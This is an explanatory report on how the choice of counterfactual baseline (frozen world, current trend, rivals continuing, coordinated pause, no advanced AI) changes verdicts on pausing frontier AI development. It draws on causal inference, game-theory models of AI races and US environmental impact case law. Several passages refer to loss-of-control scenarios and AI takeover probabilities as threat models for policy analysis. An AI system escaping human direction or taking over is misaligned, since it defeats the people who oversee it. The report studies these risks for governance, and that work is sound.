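# Choosing the counterfactual baseline when weighing the risks of frontier AI development

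## What is a counterfactual baseline?

A counterfactual baseline is an account of what would have happened if somebody had chosen differently. People who weigh the risks of artificial intelligence (AI) need one whenever they ask whether a decision makes the world safer or more dangerous. Suppose a company is deciding whether to train a model more capable than any it has built. One manager objects that training the model would add risk, because she is comparing it with a world in which the company's computers stand idle and nobody else builds anything similar. A colleague disagrees because he expects a rival to finish a comparable model four months later, with weaker safeguards. The two may agree on everything about the model itself and still disagree about whether it adds risk, because they are comparing it with different alternatives. Further tests of the model would not settle this, since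 "this adds risk" has no definite meaning until somebody names the alternative.

The World Internet Conference's *Frontier AI Safety and Governance* (2026) uses "frontier AI" to mean models at the frontier of capability, in general or in a specialised domain, and the robots and software agents that developers build on them. A model that outperforms nearly all others at writing software is an example. The definition sets no fixed threshold for model size or training compute, and the boundary moves as the technology improves. This affects baselines because "stop developing frontier AI" describes a different policy in 2026 than it did in 2023.

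### The basic relation

A baseline is the state of the world with which someone compares an action's results. For the company above, it might be a world in which a rival releases a similar model in the spring. A counterfactual is what would have happened if a given choice had been different. If the company had decided not to train its model, for instance, some of its engineers might have left for the rival. Some baselines are counterfactual, but a baseline can also be a state that actually existed, such as the world on 1 January 2023.

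The logic of the comparison is older than the dispute over AI. Holland (1986), in *Statistics and Causal Inference*, building on the work of his fellow statistician Donald Rubin, insisted that the effect of a cause is always relative to another cause. Someone who claims that A causes B almost always means that A causes B compared with some other condition, one that includes the absence of A. Holland therefore gave each thing under study two potential outcomes, one under a treatment t and one under a control c, and defined the effect as the difference:

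effect of t relative to c = Y(t) − Y(c)

Here Y is whatever the investigator has chosen to measure. In the language of decisions, the same relation is:

effect of an action = outcome with the action − outcome in the baseline

Changing the baseline changes only the outcome that an action is compared with. The sign of the difference depends on which option counts as the action. If training a model raises the chance of some disaster by two percentage points compared with pausing, then pausing lowers it by two points compared with training. A pause is as much an action as a training run is, and an advocate of either can treat the other as the baseline.

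The relation doesn't specify what to measure. *Open Problems in Frontier AI Risk Management* (Ziosi, Plueckebaum and colleagues, 2026) contrasts two kinds of industrial standard. Safety standards define risk by the probability and severity of harm to people. ISO 31000, the general standard for organisations, defines it as the effect of uncertainty on objectives, which includes opportunities as well as losses. The paper gives priority to the safety definition for frontier AI, on the ground that protecting life comes first there. Two companies using the same baseline are therefore answering different questions if one compares only harms and the other also counts lost benefits.

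### Absolute and marginal risk

Absolute risk is the total probability or expected size of a harm. Marginal risk is the difference between the absolute risk with an action or model and the absolute risk in a stated baseline. Suppose, with invented numbers, that the chance of a major AI-assisted cyberattack next year is 5% if a company releases its model and 4% if it does not. The absolute risk with the release is 5%, and the marginal risk of the release, compared with a baseline of no release, is one percentage point.

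*Assessing Risk Relative to Competitors* (Williams, Dreksler and colleagues, 2025), a brief from the Centre for the Governance of AI, says that absolute risk is usually harder to measure than the difference in risk between two worlds. Catastrophes are rare and depend heavily on circumstances, so there is little evidence for estimating the total risk. The difference can be easier to estimate because anything that contributes equally to the risk in both worlds cancels out. The brief lists several baselines for a new model, including human performance on the same task, the models of an earlier year, the company's own previous model and a competitor's model. AI companies already use such comparisons in their safety policies.

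A marginal risk figure means little without its baseline. If one company finds that its model adds one percentage point of risk over what a person could do with a search engine, and another finds that its model adds one point over the most dangerous model already on the market, the figures are the same, but the second model may be far more dangerous. *Toward a Threat Actor Profiling Taxonomy for Pre-Release Risk Management* (2026), drawing on the International AI Safety Report, notes that comparisons of marginal risk need a shared counterfactual baseline, which is often difficult to establish.

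### Static and dynamic baselines

Baselines can also be static or dynamic. A static baseline consists of conditions on one date. For example, a developer could compare a new model with what people could do using only the technology of 2023. *Distinguishing Pre-AI and Post-AI Baselines in Marginal Risk Reporting* lists this as an option for developers. A dynamic baseline includes the changes that people expect, or later observe, without the action. For the company deciding whether to train, it would include the models that rivals are likely to release next year.

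The two baselines can give different estimates of a model's effect from the same data. Suppose that criminals carried out 100 serious cyberattacks in the year before a model's release and 140 in the year after, and that they would have carried out 130 in that second year without the model. Compared with the static baseline of 100, the model's effect is 40 additional attacks, but compared with the dynamic baseline of 130, it is only 10. A static baseline can also understate the effect. If better defences would have reduced attacks to 80 without the model, but the number stayed at 100, a static comparison would show no change even though the model had caused 20 attacks.

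Anyone with access to the records can look up the figure of 100. Nobody can look up the 130 or the 80.

### The term nobody observes

Nobody can observe both potential outcomes for the same thing at the same time, which Holland called the Fundamental Problem of Causal Inference. In his example, a ten-year-old spends a year on a new arithmetic programme. We can observe the child's test score at the end of the year, but not the score the same child would have earned under the standard programme.

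A person who flicks a switch and sees the light come on feels sure of having caused it, because they assume the light would otherwise have stayed off. Holland pointed out that this confidence would weaken if the light had been going on and off by itself all evening. Frontier AI development is similar to that unreliable light. Models, safeguards and the number of users are all changing for reasons that have nothing to do with any one company's next decision, so the status quo is a poor guess at the baseline.

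Holland describes two ways around the problem. An investigator can assume stability, meaning that a measurement made earlier under the control still holds. Or the investigator can estimate the average effect over many cases instead of the effect on a single one, exposing some cases to the treatment and others to the control. Both methods depend on assumptions that usually can't be tested. Averaging works for narrow questions about AI. Researchers can give a model to half of a group of volunteers, give the other half only an internet connection, and see which half gets further with a laboratory task. But averaging doesn't work for the decision whether to train the model at all, because there is only one world and no others to use as a control.

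For larger questions, people estimate the baseline from history and judgement. *A Methodology for Quantitative AI Risk Modeling* (2025) describes one way to do this. Analysts write out a scenario, such as a particular kind of cyberattack, and estimate what each of its parameters would be if attackers did not use large language models, the systems behind chatbots. They base these estimates on how often such events have happened, on case studies and on incident reports, and at least one specialist in the relevant field reviews each scenario in full. They then use the resulting "baseline risk" to calculate how much risk the use of language models adds.

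This procedure works best when there are many similar past events. The same paper makes an exception for loss-of-control scenarios, in which an AI system escapes human direction, because they have no "baseline" in this sense. Presumably this is because they cannot happen without such systems. It is also hard to estimate from past frequencies how rivals would react if a leading company stopped training, and this is the estimate the company in the opening example needs most.

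Before a decision, the outcome of acting and the counterfactual baseline are both forecasts. Afterwards, a company that trains its model will learn something about the outcome, but it will never learn what its rival would have done if the company had held back. Experience may therefore correct a mistaken view of the model but leave a mistaken baseline uncorrected.

### Why "doing nothing" depends on who decides

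The effect of doing nothing depends on who is deciding. A company controls its own training runs, so if it does nothing, in the sense of not training, one developer leaves the field and its rivals carry on. A government controls, at least in principle, every company on its territory, and if it does nothing, in the sense of making no rule, all of those companies carry on. If a group of governments does nothing, each country is left to its own policy, but the group could also choose a joint limit, which no single company can do.

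Two developers, A and B, can produce four possible worlds: both train, only A trains, only B trains, or neither does. If B will train whatever happens, A can choose only between "both" and "only B", and A's training may have little effect. An authority over both developers can also choose "neither". Letting both train may have a large effect compared with that world, even though the models and their dangers are the same in both calculations.

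A toy calculation in the discussion around a forum post, *Marginal Risk is BS*, has the same structure with three developers. The chance of doom from superintelligent AI is 86.4% with two developers and 89.28% with three, so the third developer adds only 2.88 percentage points, while an authority able to stop all three would consider the full 89.28%. A participant objected that such calculations ignore the possibility of coordination, which is also what distinguishes a single company's choice from the authority's.

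The AI company Anthropic made a similar distinction in its own case in June 2026. According to The Irish Times' *Anthropic calls for plan to pause AI development* (2026), it held that a unilateral pause, in which one company stops while others can continue, would be easier to carry out but would mainly change who leads. It said a meaningful pause would need agreement among several well-funded laboratories, with rules on what starts it, what ends it and who oversees it. Lawfare, a publication on law and security, quotes an essay in which Anthropic says it expects it would slow or pause if other developers near the frontier verifiably did the same. Anthropic's position thus involves two baselines, one for acting alone and one for acting with others.

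Governments competing with other countries face the same difficulty as companies. Axios' *AI labs face prisoner's dilemma as momentum grows for safety slowdown* (2026) reported that American laboratories and policymakers fear that a slowdown by the United States alone would give China the lead in frontier AI. A national government has authority over its own companies but not over foreign developers, so when it estimates the effect of a national pause, it has to consider what those developers would do.

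Some proposals aim to widen the set of available choices. *Coordinated Pausing* (Alaga and Schuett), an early example, suggests that a developer whose model fails tests for dangerous capabilities should pause certain work, and that other developers should pause too once notified. Fortune (2026) reported that in July 2026 more than 1,200 employees of leading AI laboratories asked the US government to help build the tools for slowing development if that becomes necessary. According to The Decoder's *Frontier AI developers urge international coordination to pace automated research*, their statement describes the pressure on every company and country not to slow down alone and notes that the tools for coordinating do not yet exist, but it does not call for a pause. If someone builds these tools, a coordinated slowdown, which is now only a point of comparison, would become an option somebody could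 choose.

### Five candidate baselines

Most arguments about whether to pause frontier AI development rely, openly or not, on one of five baselines. "Advanced AI" in the last row means systems far more capable than today's.

| Baseline | What happens in it | What somebody has to estimate |
|---|---|---|
| Today's world, frozen | Capabilities, safeguards and patterns of use stay as they are now | The risk that already exists |
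| The current trend | Everyone, including whoever is deciding, goes on developing at about the present pace | How quickly capabilities and safeguards will change |
| Rivals continuing alone | The deciding company or country stops and the others do not | How much of the missing work rivals would do, and how carefully |
| A coordinated pause | All relevant developers stop or slow under a shared agreement or rule | Who would comply, for how long, and what they would do with the time |
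| No advanced AI, ever | Nobody builds advanced AI at any date | How people would fare in the long run without it, other dangers included |

The frozen world is a static baseline, and the other four are dynamic. In the last one, medicine, politics and the climate keep changing while AI stays roughly where it is.

If the current trend already includes a company's next model, training that model has zero effect relative to the trend by construction. The trend works better as a baseline for a change of course, such as a pause. Anyone assessing the training run itself has to take that run out of the trend and then estimate how far other developers would fill the gap.

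## How can the choice of baseline reverse a verdict on pausing?

An example with invented numbers shows how much a verdict on pausing can depend on the baseline. Suppose the chance of a catastrophe over the next decade is 10% if all developers proceed. If they all stop for good, it is still 2% because existing models remain in use. If they all join a coordinated five-year pause and then resume, it is 6%. If Developer A pauses while its rivals continue, the chance is 9% when the rivals partly fill the gap and 11% when less careful rivals take the lead.

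| Baseline | Risk in the baseline | Effect of proceeding | Verdict it supports |
|---|---|---|---|
| Everyone stops for good | 2% | +8 points | Stop |
| A coordinated five-year pause | 6% | +4 points | Arrange a joint pause |
| A pauses alone and rivals partly fill the gap | 9% | +1 point | A should pause, though this achieves little |
| A pauses alone and less careful rivals take the lead | 11% | −1 point | A should proceed |

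Every row uses the same scenario for proceeding, in which everyone proceeds with the same models and the risk is 10%. A campaigner who says that proceeding adds eight points of risk is comparing it with the 2% baseline, and a company that says it removes one point is comparing it with the 11% baseline. Both calculations are correct. The 9% and the 11% are competing forecasts of the risk if A pauses unilaterally, so at most one of them is right. The 2% and the 6% describe scenarios that A cannot bring about alone, and they could both be right whatever the effect of a unilateral pause.

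Anthropic makes the argument in the bottom row in its safety framework, the Responsible Scaling Policy. It argues that the world could become less safe if one developer paused while others went ahead without strong mitigations, because the developers with the weakest protections would set the pace and the responsible ones would lose their ability to do safety research. Anthropic adds that this situation has not yet arisen.

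### When a unilateral pause lowers risk

A short formula produces both the 9% and the 11%. Let r be the number of percentage points of risk that A's own work contributes when everyone proceeds. If A pauses, those points disappear, but rivals take over a share s of the work A has given up. This is substitution. Each unit of that work is k times as risky in the rivals' hands as it was in A's, so the rivals add r × s × k points, and the net result is:

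risk removed by A's pause = r − rsk = r(1 − sk)

In the example r is 4, which leaves 6 percentage points of risk from everyone else. If rivals take over three-quarters of A's work and are as careful as A (s = 0.75, k = 1), they add 3 points, for a total of 9%. If they take over all of it and their work is a quarter riskier than A's (s = 1, k = 1.25), they add 5 points, for a total of 11%.

A pause lowers risk if sk is below 1 and raises it if sk is above 1. The size of r affects how much is at stake but not whether the pause raises or lowers risk, so A cannot settle the matter by showing that its own models are only a small part of the danger. If rivals would take over half of A's work, they would have to be more than twice as dangerous per unit for the pause to raise risk. If they would take over three-quarters, they would have to be more than a third more dangerous. If they would replace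 everything, even the smallest difference in care would decide the verdict. Full replacement is a strong assumption, and courts have ruled on versions of it in disputes over environmental impact statements.

Each developer may sincerely believe that its rivals are less careful, and Lawfare points out that each could therefore decide to keep going. They cannot all be right. Suppose A and B would each fully replace the other's work during a pause, and B's work is 1.25 times as risky as A's. A's pause would then raise the risk, but B's would lower it, because A's work is only 0.8 times as risky as B's. The least careful developer always has a k of 1 or less, so it cannot use this argument to justify staying in the race unless its rivals would do more than replace its work.

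### What the formula leaves out

The formula gives one total for the decade and ignores when the risk arises. *Risk Ceilings and Development Deadlines* (Gan, 2026) separates two sources of danger. State hazard comes from existing models and builds up for as long as they stay in use. Step hazard is the danger of moving to a stronger model whose properties nobody yet knows. A pause removes the step hazard while it lasts, but the state hazard keeps building up. A temporary pause therefore reduces the total risk only if people use the time to make later models safer.

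*Agreements Have a Clock* (Gan, 2026) uses a model of two countries to estimate how much such learning could reduce the risk. Its inputs are illustrative, not measured. A follower is six months behind a leader, and both are heading toward AI that surpasses human scientists in every field. If both race, the chance of a global catastrophe is 80%. If the leader pauses for 12 months and uses all its computing power to serve customers, the chance is still 71%. If it moves its research computing into safety research instead, the chance falls to 29%. Most of the benefit in this model comes from the research done during the pause, and r(1 − sk) has no term for that research.

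The formula also holds the rivals' own 6 points fixed, although rivals may react. Bueno de Mesquita, Dziuda and Polborn modelled companies racing to build AI that matches or exceeds human abilities across a wide range of tasks. According to the University of Chicago's *Competition may push AI firms to favor speed over safety*, they found that if one company can convincingly commit to moving more cautiously, its competitors should slow down too. In the example, a pause by A that would otherwise raise the risk to 11% would instead bring it below 10% if it led rivals to cut their own 6 points to less than 5. Rivals might also stop altogether. If A's pause has a chance p of bringing about the coordinated pause, and otherwise raises the risk to 11%, the expected risk is 6p + 11(1 − p), which is below 10% whenever p is more than one in five.

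Whether rivals have any reason to react may depend on how dangerous the technology is. *Cooperating against Catastrophe* (Fudenberg and Koh, 2026) models two firms that choose how fast to develop while safety advances at a fixed rate. The risk of disaster depends on how far the more advanced firm is ahead of safety. When the risk is low, racing is the only equilibrium, meaning the only pattern of behaviour that neither firm would gain by abandoning alone. At intermediate risk, racing and pacing are both equilibria, and at high risk only pacing is. If real firms behaved at all like this, s would depend partly on what A's rivals believed about the danger and, at intermediate risk, on what they expected A to do, so A could not treat s as a fixed number when deciding.

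Adding percentage points of risk is also an approximation. It works well enough for risks of 10%, but two independent risks of 50% combine to 75%, not 100%.

### The same reversal in published models

In *On restraining AI development for the sake of safety*, the philosopher Joe Carlsmith, who works at Anthropic but writes in a personal capacity, gives a two-country example in which the verdict reverses in the same way. He supposes that the risk of extinction is 50% if your country builds superintelligence first, 60% if the rival does, and 10% if neither rushes. If the rival is going to rush, rushing lowers the risk by 10 points. If the rival is going to hold back, rushing raises it by 40 points. Carlsmith argues that the AI race may be closer to a stag hunt, in which each side does best by matching the other, than to the prisoner's dilemma many people describe, in which rushing is the better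 choice whatever the rival does.

In *Are we Doomed to an AI Race?*, Roussel, Lauwaert and colleagues (2026) derive this pattern formally. They assume that racing carries a 15% risk of catastrophe and ask how bad the catastrophe would have to be, relative to the benefit of winning safely, before a self-interested state preferred to pause. Each state has one threshold if its rival pauses and another if its rival races. In some conditions, the severity of the catastrophe lies above the first threshold and below the second for both states. Each should then pause if the other pauses and race if the other races, even though nobody's estimate of the danger has changed.

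The result of Gan's two-country model is less clear-cut because it depends heavily on what happens when one country reaches the final level of capability. In the main version, the first country to reach that level ends the danger from both, perhaps through some defensive intervention. In the other version, both countries continue until each has reached it.

| Policy | Catastrophe risk if the first to finish ends the danger | Catastrophe risk if both run to completion |
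|---|---|---|
| Both countries race | 80% | 99% |
| Leader alone pauses for 12 months, with safety research | 29% | 94% |
| Both pause for 24 months, with safety research | 7% | 79% |
| Leader alone adopts a monthly risk ceiling | 97% | 99% |

In the main version, pausing alone for a year is nearly as good as pausing together for a year, which gives a risk of 27%. The follower needs the full 12 months to catch up because 81% of its early progress comes from knowledge that spreads from the leader, and it gains less from this source as the gap closes, so s in the formula stays low for a while. A longer unilateral pause would let the follower overtake, and the main advantage of a joint pause is that it can last longer without this happening. If both countries run to completion, however, the leader's pause only lowers the risk from 99% to 94%. The follower's carefulness matters a great deal here.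 If its safety research were as productive as the leader's, the risk after the leader's pause would be 62%.

The risk ceiling, a rule that slows the leader's development whenever the monthly danger gets too high, produces the clearest reversal in any of these models. A regulator who looked only at the leader's own systems would approve of the ceiling, since it cuts the risk from those systems from 75% to 65%. But when the baseline includes the racing follower, the rule raises global risk from 80% to 97%. Gan attributes 67 of the original 80 points to the leader and 13 to the follower. Under the ceiling, the leader's share falls by 18 points to 49 and the follower's rises by 34 to 47, roughly as if sk were 1.9. This happens because the ceiling slows the leader late in the process, when the systems are most capable and the follower has time to catch up.

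### Applying an absolute limit

A limit on absolute risk, used instead of a baseline, cannot rank options that all exceed it. Suppose the limit is a 1% chance of catastrophe over the decade. Every world in the invented example exceeds it, including the one in which everyone stops for good. All the options are then unacceptable, and the limit gives no reason to prefer a 2% risk to an 11% risk. Choosing the lowest risk would require comparing the options with one another again.

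A more lenient limit can instead accept every option. The AI Futures Project's *How to pace the US frontier* gives the example of a cap of 1% existential risk per company per month. A company that ran a 1% risk every month would have about a 70% chance of causing a catastrophe within a decade. All five worlds in the invented example would pass this cap if their risks were spread evenly over time, since even 11% over a decade is only about 0.1% a month. So a "1%" limit can reject or accept every option, depending on the period it covers, and it doesn't rank them in either case.

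The cap also depends on a baseline, because the AI Futures Project derives it from what the United States might achieve alone while staying ahead of China. In its worked example, that means cutting the chance of an AI takeover from 75% to about 40%. The project acknowledges that the cap is "enormously high" compared with the American aviation standard, which allows a one-in-a-billion chance of catastrophic failure per flight-hour. There are separate arguments for absolute limits, but a limit doesn't help us choose among options that all exceed it.

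### Facts, control and values

People who cite different rows of the table may be disagreeing about facts, about what someone can control, or about values. If two people consider a unilateral pause by A, and one expects 9% while the other expects 11%, they disagree about s and k. They could look at how quickly rivals could get the chips and staff to replace A's work, and compare the rivals' safeguards with A's. Whether the first country to finish could end the danger from the others is also a factual question, but it is much harder to investigate in advance.

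Two people can also accept every number in the table and disagree about which scenarios are possible. A's chief executive may consider the coordinated pause unrealistic, while a legislator may think it could be introduced as a bill next year. Carlsmith's distinction between individual and collective restraint applies here. In the model described by the University of Chicago, firms may keep racing even when they expect the technology to do more harm than good, because a catastrophe would hit them whether or not they took part, so they may as well try to win. Each firm is reasoning correctly from a baseline in which the others continue.

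What an actor can control may change, however. *Racing to Ruin* (Fudenberg and Koh, 2026) models two firms that cannot restart once they stop, and the danger ends only when both have stopped. If each learns very slowly that the other has stopped, both may race forever. With fast enough monitoring, and under some technical conditions, every equilibrium ends with both stopping. Better monitoring can therefore make a coordinated pause possible, though it may not last. In Gan's main example, two countries can sustain a voluntary pause for only about 19 months, because computing power keeps growing and a country that cheats later in the pause catches up sooner. Halving the cost of monitoring extends this to almost 32 months, well short of the five years in the invented table.

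People who agree on the numbers and the available options can still disagree about values. Everyone might accept that A's pause would raise the risk from 10% to 11%, and some would still want A to pause. Carlsmith gives several reasons for dropping out of a race, including that an actor may find it unacceptable to be the one that destroys humanity, even if somebody else will do so anyway. Another person might count only the total risk and tell A to proceed. A government might accept a somewhat higher risk of extinction to avoid a world order led by its rival. Somebody who expects great benefits from advanced AI might prefer the five-year pause at 6% to the permanent stop at 2%.

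People can find out which kind of disagreement they are having by changing a number and seeing whether anyone's verdict changes. If an engineer would refuse to work on A's model whether her refusal led to 9% or to 11%, her objection does not depend on substitution, so better evidence about A's rivals would not change her mind.

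## What must the "no action" alternative in an environmental impact statement contain?

An environmental impact statement describes how a proposed project or policy would affect the environment, and an agency writes it before deciding whether to go ahead. In the United States, federal agencies must compare the proposal with not carrying it out, which is called the no-action alternative. They have done this for decades for roads, mines, oil wells and national parks, and opponents have often sued over what an agency assumed would happen without the proposal. Courts have therefore had to rule on several assumptions that also appear in arguments about AI, including the assumption that somebody else will fully replace whatever one actor withholds.

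### From a proposal to a comparison

The requirement comes from the U.S. Congress's *National Environmental Policy Act of 1969* (NEPA; 2025 text). NEPA covers major actions by federal agencies, including decisions to approve a private company's project. Suppose a company wants permission to build a bridge on federal land. The agency first asks whether the bridge would have a reasonably foreseeable significant effect on the environment. If so, it writes a full impact statement. If not, or if it cannot tell, it writes a shorter environmental assessment, unless the bridge belongs to a class of projects the agency has already excluded from review.

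A full statement briefly summarizes the proposal's purpose and need, which determine the alternatives the agency has to consider. It must consider a reasonable range of alternatives that are technically and economically feasible and that meet the purpose and need. For example, a ferry qualifies if the agency describes the need as getting people across the river, but not if it describes the need as a bridge. The agency then sets out the foreseeable effects of the bridge, the harms it could not avoid and the federal resources it would commit irreversibly, and compares the bridge with the alternatives. The statement may run to 150 pages, or 300 for an extraordinarily complex project, and the agency normally has two years to finish it.

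NEPA requires the agency only to study and disclose the effects of its choice, so the agency may still choose the most harmful option. The Harvard Environmental and Energy Law Program notes that the process has nevertheless improved many decisions, because officials learned something about a project's design or its alternatives that they would otherwise have missed.

### Two meanings of "no action"

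The Council on Environmental Quality, a White House body that advises agencies on NEPA, gave "no action" two meanings in its answer to question 3 of *Forty Most Asked Questions Concerning CEQ's National Environmental Policy Act Regulations* (1981). If an agency is revising an existing plan, such as one for managing public land, no action means continuing present management. The Council called a comparison with no management at all "a useless academic exercise". If an agency is deciding on a project, such as a dam, no action means that the project does not go ahead.

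The choice between these meanings can decide whether a proposal looks harmful. Suppose a forest's present plan lets loggers cut 1,000 trees a year and a new plan would let them cut 900. The new plan saves 100 trees a year compared with present management, but results in 900 more being cut each year than if nobody logged the forest.

The Council added that if an agency's inaction would lead to predictable actions by others, the "no action" alternative should include those actions. For example, if refusing permission for a railroad to a facility would lead someone to build a road and send the freight by truck, the statement should count the effects of the road and the extra trucks. In that case, an empty valley would be the wrong baseline for the railroad, because the valley would not stay empty if the agency refused permission.

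Two further answers concern options that an agency cannot choose. The Council wanted agencies to analyse no action even when a court or Congress had ordered them to act, because the analysis gives readers a benchmark for the size of the effects. It also wanted agencies to analyse reasonable alternatives outside their legal powers, since Congress might read the statement and change the law.

In 2023, Congress added a requirement that an agency's analysis of a no-action alternative cover any negative environmental impacts of *not* carrying out the proposal. *Congress Streamlines NEPA as Part of Debt Ceiling Package*, a commentary by the law firm Steptoe, notes that agencies had always considered no action but had not had this specific duty. The duty matters most for projects that might replace something worse. For example, refusing a wind farm may keep a coal plant running longer, and the agency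 must now include that effect in its analysis.

The 2023 sentence is badly drafted because it also requires alternatives to be feasible and to meet the purpose and need, and taking no action rarely meets a need such as a new bridge. In February 2025, according to the Harvard programme, the Council advised agencies to consider no action only if it was "feasible". It replaced that advice later in the year. If agencies applied such a test too strictly, it would remove the baseline from the statements that define the need most narrowly.

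### Baselines that already contained the project

In *Friends of Yosemite Valley v. Kempthorne* (2008), the Ninth Circuit, a federal appeals court, ruled against the National Park Service for a second time over its management of the Merced River in Yosemite National Park, California. The court had earlier found the agency's plan for the river unlawful. The Park Service then wrote a revised plan and used current management of the river as the no-action alternative, including elements of the rejected plan. The court reasoned that a no-action alternative is meaningless if it assumes the existence of the plan that the agency is proposing. The agency had used the Council's first meaning, under which present management continues, but part of its present management had no valid legal basis.

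The mistake was harder to see in *North Carolina Wildlife Federation v. North Carolina Department of Transportation* (2012), a case about a toll road of some 20 miles near Charlotte. State and federal agencies compared growth in the area with and without the road and found little difference. But their "no build" case used a regional planning organisation's forecasts of where people would live and work, which were based on the assumption that the road would exist. In effect, both scenarios included the road. The agencies had also told the public and another federal agency that the forecasts left the road out. The Fourth Circuit held that they had broken the law by failing to disclose the assumption and by giving the public false information about it.

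This could happen without any official intending it. A planning organisation had good reason to include a road it expected to be built, and its figures became misleading only when someone else used them to describe a world without the road. After the ruling, the agencies redid their analysis and approved the road again. The Fourth Circuit upheld the second approval in 2016, and the road opened in 2018.

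### Would somebody else have dug the coal?

The Tenth Circuit considered the question of substitution in *WildEarth Guardians v. United States Bureau of Land Management* (2017). The Bureau had proposed to lease four tracts in Wyoming's Powder River Basin that held about two billion tons of coal. The leases would extend the life of one mine by roughly four years and another by roughly nine. Together, the two mines produced about a fifth of the country's coal. Burning the coal from the leases would release about 382 million tons of carbon dioxide a year, or about 6% of US emissions in 2008.

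The Bureau nevertheless concluded that the leases would not appreciably change national emissions. It argued that if it refused them, other mines would supply the same amount of coal. It based this on government forecasts that energy demand would rise and that coal would remain the largest source of electricity. Its argument is equivalent to setting both s and k to 1 in the substitution formula for a unilateral pause.

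WildEarth Guardians, an environmental group, objected that other mines would struggle to supply so much coal at the same price, so cleaner sources of electricity would become more competitive. The court agreed that the Bureau had made a "long logical leap". A forecast that people will want more coal overall doesn't show that they will buy the same amount if a fifth of the supply disappears. They would do so only if losing that supply didn't raise the price, or if a higher price led no buyers to switch.

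The Bureau also wrote that coal from the basin had been gaining customers because it was cheaper than other American coal, and that any replacement would cost more, yet it denied that losing the cheap coal would affect demand. According to Justia's *WildEarth Guardians v. Bureau of Land Management* (2017), the court found the analysis arbitrary and capricious, the usual legal standard for overturning an agency's reasoning, because the Bureau had left out information pertinent to its choice. This was the first major decision by a federal appeals court to address the theory of perfect substitution directly, according to E&E News' *Court spurns BLM's 'irrational' approach to climate review*.

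The court rejected the claim that other mines would replace all of the coal, but it did not rule out partial replacement. With this much coal, even a small shortfall matters. If other mines had replaced 90% of it with equally polluting coal, refusing the leases would still have cut emissions by about 38 million tons a year.

*Center for Biological Diversity v. Bernhardt* (2020) concerned the stronger claim that refusing a project would make matters worse. A company wanted to drill for oil from an artificial island off the north coast of Alaska. The Bureau of Ocean Energy Management, another federal agency, concluded that greenhouse gas emissions would be higher without the project, because oil produced under weaker environmental standards would replace the project's oil. An AI developer makes the same argument when it claims that pausing would let less careful rivals take the lead.

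The agency's economic model left out a fall in foreign oil consumption. Without the project, Alaska would produce less oil, which would slightly raise the world price and lead people in other countries to burn less. The agency counted the emissions from replacement oil but not this fall in consumption, so it overstated emissions under the no-action alternative. It said it could not estimate the foreign effect reliably. The Ninth Circuit held that the agency had to give an estimate or explain more fully why it could not, and overturned the project's approval.

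Both agencies included the reactions that favoured the project and left out a reaction that counted against it. The Alaskan case also shows that an agency with good figures for its own country can still get the sign of the effect wrong if its analysis omits a large reaction abroad.

### The law in December 2026

Much of the guidance behind these rulings has lost its official standing. In February 2025 the Council issued an interim rule, *Removal of National Environmental Policy Act Implementing Regulations* (2025), which removed its NEPA regulations effective 11 April. Those regulations had explicitly required a no-action alternative. A final rule of the same name (2026) confirmed the removal. The Council now also marks the "Forty Questions" as withdrawn, probably as one of 18 guidance documents it withdrew on 29 June 2026. The Department of Energy's *Notification of Withdrawal of Certain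 CEQ Guidance Documents* (2026) says the Council will consider whether to update, replace or reissue them.

Agencies now rely on the Act itself, court rulings and their own procedures. According to its *National Environmental Policy Act Implementing Regulations* (2026), the Department of the Interior, which includes the Bureau of Land Management, keeps most of its procedures in a handbook that it can change more quickly than a regulation. The Sabin Center for Climate Change Law's *DOI Announces Major Rescission of NEPA Regulations* (2026) reports that the department rescinded more than 80% of its earlier rules, including the duty to analyse cumulative impacts (the combined effects of many separate actions). The Council offers agencies an optional template.

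The Supreme Court changed the law in the same period, in *Seven County Infrastructure Coalition v. Eagle County* (2025). The case was about an 88-mile railway in the Uinta Basin, an oil-producing area of Utah. A lower court had ruled that the Surface Transportation Board, which approves new railways, should have studied the additional oil drilling at one end of the line and the refining at the other. The Supreme Court reversed that ruling 8–0, according to SCOTUSblog's *Seven County Infrastructure Coalition v. Eagle County, Colorado*. It held that courts must give an agency substantial deference about what belongs in a statement, and that NEPA does not require the agency to consider projects that are separate in time or place from its own.

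Lawyers disagree about how much this changed. Columbia Law School's *Seven County Infrastructure Coalition* (2025) says the decision may have clarified the standards for reviewing agencies, modified them or invented new ones. The law firm Fredrikson notes that the justices were also divided. Justice Kavanaugh, writing for the majority, called a "course correction" necessary, while Justice Sotomayor thought the result followed from earlier cases.

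In *Implementation of the National Environmental Policy Act*, a memorandum to agencies, the Council's chairman, Scarlett (2025), reads the ruling to mean that agencies need not analyse the effects of other projects that a third party would have to initiate. That seems to cover replacement coal from somebody else's mine, and a road that somebody builds because a proposed railroad is not built. Under the "Forty Questions", an agency should have included such reactions in the no-action alternative if they were predictable. On Scarlett's reading, it may include them if that would help it to decide, and should then explain where it ended its analysis.

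The 2023 amendment, by contrast, gives agencies a reason to consider how third parties would react, because the harms of not acting often come about through them. To describe the harm of refusing a wind farm, for example, an agency has to say who would generate the electricity instead. An agency might be tempted to apply the two rules selectively, counting other people's reactions where they make inaction look bad and leaving them out elsewhere. The coal and oil cases suggest that a court could still object. The Supreme Court still requires an agency's final decision to be reasonable and reasonably explained, though judges must now defer more to the agency.

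Scarlett also stresses that an effect does not become legally relevant just because it is foreseeable and would not have happened without the agency's action. On this point, the law does not simply subtract one outcome from another. More drilling in Utah could be an effect of the railway, in Holland's sense, and the Board would still not have to study it. A legal baseline can be narrower than a causal one because it also determines who is responsible for what.

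### The European rule

The European Union's directive on environmental impact assessment, as amended in 2014, requires a project's developer to describe the current state of the environment (the "baseline scenario"). The developer must also outline how that state would probably evolve without the project, as far as reasonable effort and available knowledge allow.

In this report's terms, the first description is a static baseline and the second a dynamic one. Asking for both lets readers see how much of the claimed effect depends on a forecast. If a marsh has 500 nesting birds today and a developer expects drought to leave 200 in ten years, a port that also leaves 200 will appear harmless only against the dynamic baseline. Critics of the port then know to examine the drought forecast.

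The directive, however, refers to "natural changes" from the current state. Droughts and silting rivers clearly qualify, but a competitor's decision to build a port across the bay may not. A separate 2001 directive on public plans and programmes requires a description of how the environment would probably change without the plan, and does not restrict this to natural changes. The American guidance of 1981 was more explicit than either directive about what other people would do.

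### An impact statement for a frontier model

NEPA does not cover a private company's decision to train an AI model, because no federal agency makes that decision. An agency might have to review a data centre on federal land. It would study the building and its water and power use, but would probably say little about what the models inside could do.

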